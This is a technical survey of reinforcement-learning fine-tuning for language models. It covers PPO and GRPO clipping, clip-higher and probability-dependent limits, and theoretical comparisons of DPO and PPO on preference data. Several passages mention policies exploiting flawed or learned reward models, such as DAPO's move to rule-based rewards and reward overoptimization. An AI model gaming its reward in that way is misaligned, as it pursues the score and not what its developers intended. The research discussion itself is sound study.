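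With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. For a token with an old probability of 0.01, that limit is 0.012. For a token at 0.9, it would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits the increase. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training models to reason, uses these numbers to argue that clipping favours tokens that are already likely.

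A rare token also reaches its limit sooner. Suppose a step raises a token's logit by 0.2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. A token with probability 0.01 rises to 0.0122, a ratio of 1.22, which is past the limit, while a token with probability 0.9 rises to 0.917, a ratio of only 1.02.

Clipping a rare token's update can have a large effect on the whole response, because a response is never more probable than its rarest token. For example, a 100-token response might have 99 tokens with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.001. If one round multiplied the rare token's probability by 1.2, the response's probability would be at most 0.0012, even if the other 99 tokens became certain.

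### What clipping leaves unrestricted

Clipping matters more when a method takes many steps on each batch, because the ratio is 1 at the first step and changes as the model is updated. *DAPO* takes 16 steps per batch, while one to four are common for PPO. In practice, the ratio can differ slightly from 1 even before the first step, because developers often use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients, and the two give slightly different probabilities (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*).

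A token's probability ratio can still leave the clipping interval. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) note in *OR Else* that clipping limits neither the size of an optimiser step nor the policy's total drift. A single step can move the ratio well past the limit. Gradients from other tokens can then move it further through the shared weights, and the clipped term doesn't pull it back.

Their experiment is one of the few on clipping that use a learned reward model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Late in the PPO runs, the average absolute log-ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the batch was about 0.3 to 0.5. At that size, a token's probability has changed by a factor of 1.35 to 1.65, whereas the upper clipping limit is 1.2. The runs were small, with four prompts per batch on a single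 consumer graphics card, so this much drift may not be typical.

Clipping has no direct effect on tokens that the policy did not sample. For a token that the policy does sample, the probability ratio resets to 1 every round, so growth compounds. If the token's probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, it rises from 0.0001 to 0.5 in about 47 rounds, but only if the policy samples the token every round, which is unlikely at first. If each round draws 1,000 samples at that position and the token's probability grows only in rounds where it appears, the same increase takes nearly 100 rounds on average, with no growth in roughly half of them.

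The KL penalty resists the accumulated rise in a token's probability. Once that probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.5, the penalty subtracts $\beta\log 5000 \approx 8.5\beta$ from the token's reward whenever the policy samples it. Without a KL penalty, a run lacks this resistance, however narrow the clipping interval is.

### GRPO and the raised upper limit

Most recent research on clipping uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which keeps PPO's clipped ratio. If the policy writes $G$ responses to a prompt and they earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, response $i$ receives the advantage

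$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in the response gets this same advantage. If one response out of 16 is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, each token of the correct response has an advantage of about 3.9 and each token of the others about −0.26. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, including any odd token in it, whether or not that token helped.

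*DAPO* reports that the policy's entropy fell quickly in its first runs with PPO and GRPO. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and it is near zero when one token has almost all of it. Responses to the same prompt became nearly identical, which left GRPO with little to compare. The tokens that reached the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2. The researchers raised that limit from 1.2 to 1.28, a change they call "clip-higher". They kept the lower limit at 0.8 because they expected that reducing it would push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

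Raising the limit kept entropy higher. It was one of a sequence of modifications to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 36% to 38% when this change was added. All the modifications together raised the score from 30% to 50%, so the higher limit accounted for a small part of the gain.

Raising the limit from 20% to 28% lifts the ceiling for a token at 0.01 from 0.012 to 0.0128. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, call the difference negligible. It is negligible in one round, but it compounds over many. A token that grows by 28% in each of 20 rounds becomes 139 times as likely, compared with 38 times if it grows by 20%.

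### How the two limits change entropy

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of the two limits. Once a token's probability has risen by 20%, the upper limit cancels updates that would raise it further. This mostly affects rare tokens, so more probability stays with the most likely token and entropy falls. The lower limit cancels updates that would further reduce a token's probability once it has fallen by 20%. These tokens are also mostly rare, so they keep more of their probability and entropy rises.

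The proof depends on one token dominating at most positions. This was true of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. A model with random weights, whose predictions are nearly uniform, showed no such bias.

To separate the effect of clipping from that of learning, Park and colleagues trained models on random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. Entropy still fell with both limits at 0.2. They also tested a single update with AdamW, changing only the limits. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. This test matters because the proof assumes a table of independent logits and a simpler optimiser than AdamW, which developers usually use.

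For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with real rewards for correct mathematics answers, removing the upper limit raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, averaged over four benchmarks. The average accuracy of a single attempt hardly changed, going from 38.0% to 38.2%. The gain thus came from preserving a wider range of solutions. Removing the lower limit instead reduced the two averages to 50.2% and 35.6%, though both drops are within about one standard deviation of the variation between runs.

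Some researchers have used the same bias to explain why training on random rewards can improve a model, since clipping would favour behaviour that is already likely and often correct. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that others dispute this explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues trained two checkpoints of the same model on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one 2.9. This suggests that the explanation is incomplete, because the gain also depends on the starting model.

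### Which tokens reach the limits

Two studies examined which words clipping affects. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to give shorter answers. About 1% of tokens were beyond a clipping limit, and these had much lower probabilities than other tokens. Many of those beyond the upper limit were words that begin a new step or change direction, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, a comparison of reinforcement-learning techniques, found "therefore", "if" and "but" among the most affected words. When they raised the upper limit to 1.28, the most affected words were common ones such as "is" and "the".

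These words could matter a great deal, because a different connective can lead to a different argument. But raising the limit did not help every model. In the Alibaba comparison, it slowed the loss of entropy and improved accuracy in models that had already been post-trained. In base models, which had only been pretrained, it had little effect on entropy and sometimes reduced accuracy. Only about 0.3% of tokens in the base models reached a limit at all. The best setting was 1.32, the highest value tested, for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 1.28 for one with 8 billion.

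### Limits that depend on a token's probability

Several proposals from 2026 replace the fixed percentage with a limit that depends on the token's old probability $p$, on the argument that the ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, but the increase is only about 0.1 percentage points. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 changes by 19 percentage points, yet its ratio of 0.81 is still inside PPO's interval.

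*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit $\delta$ on the divergence between the old and new next-token distributions. For each sampled token, it calculates the highest and lowest ratios of new to old probability that this limit would allow if the probabilities of all other tokens changed by the same factor. These two ratios have to be found numerically if the divergence is KL from the old policy to the new one, but other divergences give a formula. For total variation, which is half the sum of all absolute changes in probability, the ratios are $1 \pm \delta/p$, where $p$ is the token's old probability.

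Cai and colleagues approximate the KL divergence by $\tfrac12\sum p\,(\rho-1)^2$ and allow every token the same share of it. The result is a limit that widens as the token becomes rarer:

$$|\rho - 1| \le \sqrt{\delta/p}$$

A third approach limits the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, so that $|\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{old}}| \le \delta$. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a version that removes the gradient of any token beyond this limit if the update would take it further away. Yao and colleagues replace that abrupt cut-off with a weight on the gradient. For a token moving away from its old probability, the weight is

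$$w = 1 - \frac{|\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{old}}|}{\delta}$$

It shrinks to zero at the limit and becomes negative beyond it, so the gradient pushes the token's probability back toward the limit, which PPO's clipping does not do.

The table applies the rules to tokens with four different old probabilities, using settings from the experiments. Each entry is the probability above which a further increase no longer improves the objective in that round. "None" means the limit would be above 1.

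| Old probability | Fixed ratio, 1.2 | Clip-higher, 1.28 | Square-root rule, δ = 0.05 | KL limit, δ = 0.05 | Absolute change, δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.00013 | 0.0023 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | None | None | None | 0.97 | None |

The rules give nearly the same result for a token with probability 0.5, but their results differ by a factor of more than 1,000 for a token with probability 0.0001. Cai and colleagues also capped the ratio at 10 in their experiments, which would lower their entry for the rarest token to 0.001.

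All three approaches improved results on mathematics problems. Li and colleagues compared their KL limit with GRPO and clip-higher on four models. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy over three competitions was 17.6% with GRPO, 20.5% with clip-higher and 22.0% with the KL limit. Tokens with probabilities below 0.2 hardly ever reached the new upper limit. Under the fixed limits of GRPO and clip-higher, such tokens accounted for about a fifth of all clipping, and for as much as 60% in the first 50 steps of GRPO. Entropy settled at about 0.2 with the KL limit, compared with 0.02 with GRPO. The gain depended on $\delta$. With $\delta$ set to 0.03 and 0.10, the same model reached 20.4% and 20.3%, no better than with clip-higher.

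Cai and colleagues report a larger gain. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 38.5% over seven competitions with the square-root rule, 30.6% with DAPO and 28.5% with GRPO. They also tried the rule in PPO with a value model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it added 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points across four model sizes.

They attribute the gain to giving rare tokens more room to change and common tokens less, and illustrate this with $\delta = 0.02$. At that value, a token with probability 0.8 can rise to about 0.93, while PPO lets it reach 0.96. But their experiments use $\delta = 0.05$ by default, which makes the rule looser than PPO's at every probability, so the main comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the shift toward rare tokens or from looser limits overall. A more informative test used $\delta = 0.02$, which is stricter than PPO for every token with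 probability above 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter model still scored 40.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 31.7% for GRPO.

Yao and colleagues found that their method matched or beat the best alternative in all six settings. They report a threshold of 12.5, but a probability cannot change by more than 1, so it is unclear how strongly the penalty acted in these runs.

### The case for keeping a limit

PPO clips because old samples become misleading as the policy changes. The gradient of an unclipped token includes the factor $\rho$, so a token whose probability has grown 100-fold since sampling counts 100 times as much. Cai and colleagues measure the resulting noise by $p\rho^2$, where $p$ is the token's probability at sampling. A token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.1 would contribute 100 to this quantity, and one that stayed at 0.9 would contribute 0.9, so a few draws of such rare tokens could dominate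 an update. Rare tokens are sampled often enough for this to matter. In a sample from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less. Another reason for caution is Yang and colleagues' finding that rare tokens already have an outsized effect on the probabilities of common ones.

Removing or widening the clipping limits sometimes hurt performance. When Yao and colleagues removed the limit entirely, performance dropped in three of six settings, in one case from 25% to 17% accuracy. It did not drop in the other three, and in some of those it was better than with fixed ratio limits. Cai and colleagues made their upper limit much wider than the lower one, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to about 28%, below GRPO. Entropy grew rapidly before the reward collapsed, which they attribute to probabilities becoming easier to raise than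 to lower. But Park and colleagues' model improved when they removed the upper limit, so the risk depends on the model and the rest of the training setup.

Looser limits on rare tokens seem to be safe partly because common tokens are kept under tighter ones. Li and colleagues tested this by keeping the wide limits for rare tokens but relaxing those for common tokens to match clip-higher. Average accuracy fell on all four models, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

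Arithmetic and counts of the affected tokens strongly support the claim that clipping holds back rare tokens, but the evidence that it holds back useful ones is weaker. These studies mostly compare the scores of whole training runs, and GRPO gives every token in a correct answer the same credit, so a "Wait" that reached the clipping limit may have led to the solution or only appeared in the same answer. The results for base models also show that clipping can happen too rarely to matter.

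### What carries over to preference tuning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from training on math problems whose answers a program can check. Preference tuning with PPO uses the same clipped objective, so the same arithmetic applies. Clipping probably affects entropy there too, since the effect depends on how language models distribute probability and appeared even when rewards were random. The effect may be weaker, because ratios have fewer chances to leave the interval in a run with one to four gradient steps per batch than in a run with 16.

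The accuracy gains in *DAPO* are a less reliable guide to preference tuning. *DAPO* replaced the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, because policies tend to exploit learned rewards. It also dropped the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. With the rule, a rare response that scores well is usually correct, though it can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In preference tuning, such a response may be good, or the reward model may have misjudged it, and clipping slows the rise in probability in both cases.

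Rane and colleagues' experiment is only limited evidence on this question. Replacing PPO's clipping with a smoother rule raised the average reward-model score from 0.195 to 0.500, while the same change to GRPO lowered it from 0.488 to 0.457. The experiment ran each method only three times. The reward model matched the human labels on only 60% to 61% of pairs, even among those it had trained on, so a higher score is weak evidence of better quality.

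The choice of limit could matter more when the reward is unreliable. If the policy sampled a token in every round and the token's probability rose exactly to its limit each time, the probability would go from 0.0001 to 0.5 in 47 rounds under the fixed ratio limit. Under a limit of 0.15 on the absolute change, it would take four rounds. The faster rise would help with a good answer that the policy rarely writes, but if the reward model overrated a response, developers would have much less time to notice the error before the response became common.

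## What preference pairs leave undetermined about unseen responses

Clipping affects how quickly PPO approaches its optimum. The optimum itself depends on the reward, which developers learn from a finite set of preference pairs. Those pairs give no direct information about responses they don't include.

The DPO loss depends only on $h_\pi$, the difference between the two implicit rewards within each pair. If both responses in a pair become ten times less probable, both implicit rewards fall by the same amount and the loss doesn't change. The probability they lose can go to any response outside the pair.

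*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-response example of this for a related method, and the same reasoning applies to DPO. The reference model gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ a probability of 1/3 each, but the data compare only $y_1$ with $y_2$. Suppose labellers prefer $y_1$ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and $\beta=1$. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever $y_1$ is $e\approx2.72$ times as probable as $y_2$. All three policies below satisfy this condition.

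| Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | Score for $y_3$ that makes this policy optimal, if $y_1$ scores 1 and $y_2$ scores 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.724, 0.266, 0.010 | −3.3 |
| 0.507, 0.186, 0.307 | 0.5 |
| 0.073, 0.027, 0.900 | 3.5 |

An explicit reward model's loss also depends only on score differences within pairs, so every score for $y_3$ fits the data equally well. If the true reward of $y_3$ is −2, the last policy in the table would win only 27% of comparisons with the reference model. A policy can therefore reach the lowest possible DPO loss and still be much worse than the model it started from.

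### Xu and colleagues' theorem

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO leaves more undetermined than PPO does. Their Theorem 4.1 defines the PPO set as every policy obtainable by fitting a reward model to the data as well as possible and then finding the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective. The DPO set contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same data. According to the theorem, the PPO set is a proper subset of the DPO set.

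Any policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward also minimises the DPO loss. To see why, note that every policy $\pi$ defines a reward $h_\pi$ whose reward-model loss equals the DPO loss of $\pi$, and every reward $r$ defines an optimal policy whose DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of $r$. The two losses therefore have the same minimum, and an optimal policy for a best-fitting reward attains it. This means DPO could also arrive at any policy that PPO finds by exploiting a flawed reward model.

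To show that the PPO set is smaller, Xu and colleagues use three responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a single pair in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

This loss reaches its lowest value, zero, whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises the loss, although it gives 90% probability to a response that the reference model never produces. PPO's optimum is (1, 0, 0), because $\pi^*$ gives no probability to a response that the reference model never produces. The DPO loss never divides by the zero reference probability of $y_3$, because $y_3$ is not in the data.

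The example assumes that $y_3$ has a reference probability of exactly zero, that the labels for the pair are unanimous, and that DPO may end at any policy that minimises its loss.

### Objections to the premises

Ma and colleagues reject the last premise. They prove that a response with zero reference probability stays at zero during DPO training if it is absent from the data, because, as in the toy model, an update changes such a response's probability in proportion to its current value. Standard DPO starts from the reference model, so it cannot reach (0.1, 0, 0.9) in Xu and colleagues' example.

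The two results answer different questions, although Ma and colleagues present theirs as showing that Xu and colleagues are wrong. Xu and colleagues describe which policies minimise the loss, while Ma and colleagues describe which policies training can reach. Ma and colleagues' proof also wouldn't cover a policy that starts with a positive probability for $y_3$, which could happen if a developer blocked a token in the reference model but not in the policy.

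Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage*, object to the unanimous labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference that holds 100% of the time requires an infinite reward gap, but they think it is natural to assume that true rewards are bounded. They also point out that the example allows DPO's reward estimate to be wrong by any amount.

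Their own example avoids both problems. The true rewards are finite, and DPO's estimates for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are each too low by a small amount $\kappa$. In the simplest version of their proof, this gives

$$\pi(y_i)=\pi^*(y_i)\,e^{-\kappa/\beta}\quad\text{for } i=1,2, \qquad \pi(y_3)=1-e^{-\kappa/\beta}$$

With an error of $\kappa=0.1$, the unseen response gets 9.5% of the probability if $\beta=1$ and 63% if $\beta=0.1$. Its reference probability is still zero, so the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite and the policy's score on the shared objective is minus infinity. A small error on the responses in the data therefore doesn't limit how badly the policy can do outside the data. But because the reference probability is zero, Ma and colleagues' argument applies here too, and DPO training that starts from the reference model would not reach this policy.

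### When the two solution sets coincide

An ordinary language model gives every response a positive probability. Any policy $\pi$ that does the same is then the exact optimum for its own implicit reward $h_\pi$. The DPO loss of $\pi$ equals the reward-model loss of $h_\pi$, so $\pi$ minimises the first exactly when $h_\pi$ minimises the second. If the reward model can assign any score to any response, the PPO set and the DPO set are therefore identical. Both contain policies that put 90% or 99% of their probability on an unseen response.

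Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove a similar equivalence that holds even if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as some finite reward minimises the loss. No finite reward minimises it when the labels are unanimous, but the correspondence still holds for policies and rewards whose loss approaches the minimum.

The strict part of Xu and colleagues' theorem depends on the reference model giving some response zero probability. An ordinary language model gives every response some probability, so any difference between PPO and DPO has to come from limits on the rewards or policies, or from how training selects among solutions that fit equally well.

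Limits on the rewards make some difference. Song and colleagues concede that PPO would fail in much the same way if the reward model gave an unseen response an unlimited score. But they consider this unrealistic, because a network's scores are finite and developers commonly normalise them during training. DPO's implicit reward has no comparable bound. Song and colleagues build on this contrast in their theorems on how much of the response space the data must cover.

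The strength of this protection depends on $\beta$. In the earlier example, where each response has a reference probability of 1/3, suppose the reward model can output only scores from −1 to 1. The scores that favour $y_3$ most while keeping a gap of 1 between $y_1$ and $y_2$ are 0 for $y_1$, −1 for $y_2$ and 1 for $y_3$. With $\beta=1$, PPO's optimum gives $y_3$ at most 67%, whereas DPO's loss allows anything up to 100%. With $\beta=0.1$, PPO's optimum can give $y_3$ more than 99.99%, so bounding the scores hardly restricts it.

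Training also narrows the choice. In the toy model, DPO does not change the logit of $y_3$. Starting from equal probabilities, it ends at the middle row of the table, where $y_3$ has fallen from 33% to 31%. A reward model with a separate score for each response, starting from zero, ends with scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 0. PPO's optimum for those scores is the same policy. With independent scores, the two methods therefore treat the unseen response identically, even though the data are consistent with almost any probability for it.

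### A test with small networks

DPO and PPO can differ when responses share network weights. Xu and colleagues tested both methods on a synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks. Each prompt had one best response, and the preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of several uncovered responses above their reference levels, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy.

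Xu and colleagues offer this test as practical support for their theorem and attribute PPO's success to its KL penalty. But the theorem depends on a zero-probability case, and this response starts at 0.11. DPO's loss is also derived from an objective with the same penalty. At its exact optimum, PPO would have doubled the response's probability too if the reward model had scored it $0.74\beta$ above the normalising term $\beta\log Z(x)$. The test is therefore better evidence about how particular networks fill in missing values and how far training moves them than about the two solution sets. A plausible reason for the difference is that PPO samples uncovered responses during training and applies the penalty to them directly.

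When Ma and colleagues hid some prompt-response combinations in an experiment, they saw no clear problem with unseen responses. They suggest that the earlier result reflects an extreme design in which one response is right and all the others are equally bad. In their data, responses became gradually worse the further they were from the best one. That could make it easier to infer the quality of a missing response from its neighbours, though they did not test this explanation separately.

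### The null-space argument

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use linear algebra to describe everything that a set of pairs leaves undetermined. They list every possible combination of prompt and response, and represent each comparison as a vector $q_i$ with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then

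$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i g\Big(\beta\,q_i^{\top}\big(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

where DPO uses $g(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$. Adding a vector $v$ to $\log\pi$ has no effect on the loss if $q_i^{\top}v=0$ for every comparison. These vectors form the null space of the data. Each comparison can remove at most one dimension from it, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so nearly all the dimensions remain. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 restricts them only slightly.

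They illustrate this with a dataset of two contradictory comparisons, $\{y_1\succ y_2,\ y_2\succ y_1\}$, which leaves out a third possible response, $y_3$. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes the loss. The policy's probabilities for the three responses could be (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), or in the limit (0, 0, 1).

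Lowering the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged, whatever the labels are. Such a freedom among the responses in the data therefore doesn't require conflicting preferences, which Rafailov and colleagues present as one way to create it. The contradictory labels matter because they place the loss's minimum at a finite ratio between the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. With only $y_1\succ y_2$ in the data, the loss would keep falling as that ratio grew.

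The vectors $q_i$ also appear in the loss of an explicit reward model, so its scores have the same null space. The undetermined values are the policy's own probabilities in DPO, but reward scores in PPO. A response's undetermined score affects the PPO policy only when the policy samples that response or another that shares weights with it.

Rafailov and colleagues then tested how training resolves what the preference pairs leave undetermined. They built a small decision tree in which a policy makes three choices in a row, each from three options, so there are 27 possible paths. They first trained a recurrent neural network to imitate three of the paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of those three. For the preference training, they tried DPO, IPO (a variant with a different loss) and SLiC (a third direct method), each with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

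All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the preference data, mainly to a few of them, and the paths in the pair often lost much of their probability. In the toy model with one logit per response, every unseen response changes by the same percentage, so this concentration must come from the choices and weights that paths share.

The DPO results varied a great deal between runs. In one run the preferred path kept much of its probability, and three more runs with the same settings were also noisy. Rafailov and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that many different policies minimise the loss. But they trained on a single comparison, which they acknowledge is an extreme shortage of data, and they did not test PPO with a reward model trained on that comparison. The experiment shows that direct methods can favour unseen responses, but not that PPO would have avoided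 doing so.

### Near-certain preferences

The data can also make a ratio too extreme. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO's KL control stops working when labellers always prefer one response to another. The Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite reward gap, so at the optimum the rejected response has zero probability relative to the preferred one, however large $\beta$ is.

Labels can be unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it about 51% of the time, and with only one labeller, the label is always unanimous. In a large response space, many responses appear in the data only once or twice, so they may never win a comparison. DPO's optimum excludes such a response even if a fifth of people would have preferred it.

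Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a problem with three responses and one consistent label for each pair. They trained a table of three logits for 18,000 steps. DPO's policy converged to always choosing the winner for every value of $\beta$ they tried.

A reward model that fitted the same labels perfectly would cause the same problem for PPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that PPO is more robust in practice because developers regularise reward models, which keeps the scores finite and the reward gap smaller than a perfect fit would require. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, but its training also slows down before the policy reaches the extreme. In the toy model, the gradient on a pair shrinks as $\sigma(-m)$, so the margin $m$ eventually grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping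 early can limit the overfitting, and language models normally get far less training per comparison than 18,000 steps on three labels.

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), gives each pair a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

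Suppose there are only two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and labellers always prefer the first. IPO's optimum gives the first response 62% with $\beta=1$ and 99.3% with $\beta=0.1$, while DPO's gives it 100% in both cases. Under IPO, $\beta$ therefore still controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

However, IPO does not determine what happens to responses outside the pairs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO keeps the probability ratio within a pair close to its reference value, but not each response's own probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the comparisons can include every response the reference model can produce. Their three-response example violates this assumption because $y_3$ never appears in the comparisons,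 and its solution is not unique. IPO's results in the tree experiment fit this analysis.

### Restricted policies

With enough comparisons between all the responses, the null space would no longer matter, but DPO could still go wrong. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons. The policy may be unable to represent the true reward, or the preferences may not correspond to any reward.

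Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee study the restricted policy in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2026). According to Wills and colleagues, the paper assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and shows that limits on the policy can prevent its implicit rewards from matching the true ones. DPO uses one network as both policy and reward estimate, so a limit on the policy also limits the reward estimate.

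For example, take three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and −2 and a reference probability of 1/3 each. Suppose the policy has a single adjustable weight $\theta$, which adds $\theta$ to the logit of $y_1$, nothing to that of $y_2$ and $2\theta$ to that of $y_3$. The weight might represent a preference for length, with $y_3$ as the longest response. Labellers compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ and $y_2$ with $y_3$, and provide unlimited labels. With $\beta=1$, DPO would set $\theta=1$ if trained only on the first comparison and $\theta=-1$ if trained only on the second, so its optimum on both depends on how often each appears. The exact optima are as follows.

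| Policy | Share of pairs that include $y_3$ | Probability of $y_3$ | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | | 33% | −0.33 |
| DPO | 10% | 48% | −0.64 |
| DPO | 50% | 20% | −0.09 |
| PPO with an accurate reward model | Either | 16% | −0.03 |

When only a tenth of the pairs include $y_3$, DPO makes the worst response more common and lowers the mean reward below that of the reference model. An explicit reward model with a separate score for each response would fit both comparisons exactly, however often each one appears. PPO then searches for the best restricted policy under those scores, and weights errors by how often the policy produces each response instead of how often that response appears in the data.

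The advantage depends on the reward model being more flexible than the policy. If the reward model could also adjust only one weight in the same way, it would make the same compromise as DPO. Real language models are far less restricted than the policy in this example, but they also have far more responses to represent.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

Wills and colleagues concentrate on preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model. Let $f^*(y,y')$ be the log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. If each response has a reward, $f^*$ is a difference between two rewards, so going around any three responses must give zero:

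$$f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1)=0$$

The triangle-curl is the average squared violation of this rule. Preferences that go in a circle violate the rule, but so can preferences with a clear order. Suppose people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$ and $y_1$ to $y_3$, each 73% of the time. The log-odds around the triangle are then 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would have to prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ 88% of the time.

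Wills and colleagues bound the gap between the best available policy's loss and the lowest loss that any predictor of preferences could reach. The upper bound includes a term for the network's limits, which shrinks as the network grows, and a term equal to 1/24 of the triangle-curl, which does not. They also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl for cases where all predicted and true preferences stay at least a fixed distance from 0% and 100%. In those cases, increasing the model's size cannot remove the error. For a finite dataset, two further terms account for the network's capacity to overfit and for chance in the sample. The analysis excludes completely certain preferences, the case that concerns Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues.

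This limit applies to PPO as well as DPO, since PPO's explicit reward model also gives each response a single score. It explains why both methods can misjudge preferences, but not why they would treat unseen responses differently.

The theory also connects the loss to contextual preference accuracy, which is how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other response's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. A policy's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of its excess loss. For example, an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees an accuracy within 14 percentage points of the best.

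Wills and colleagues caution that good accuracy doesn't show that a policy writes better responses, partly because both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio improves. Accuracy is also measured only on pairs from the distribution that produced the training data. In the first example, where that distribution contains only $y_1$ and $y_2$, a policy that gives the unseen response 1% probability has the same accuracy as one that gives it 90%.

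## How much of the response space the data must cover

Training on a preference dataset checks a policy's rewards only on the responses in the dataset, but the trained policy generates its own. Coverage is how well the training responses represent the ones the policy will generate. Theorists measure it with the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, usually assuming the reference model generated the training pairs. If a policy generates a response 1,000 times as often as the reference model did, a reward error on that response matters 1,000 times as much in use as it did in training.

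### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, the conference version of their 2024 paper on coverage, use two definitions. Global coverage holds if a single constant limits the ratio for every possible policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi$$

Global coverage requires the reference model to give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$, because a policy can put all its probability on one response. Local coverage needs a constant $C_\varepsilon$ only for policies in the KL ball $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon$. This condition applies to fewer policies, so $C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$.

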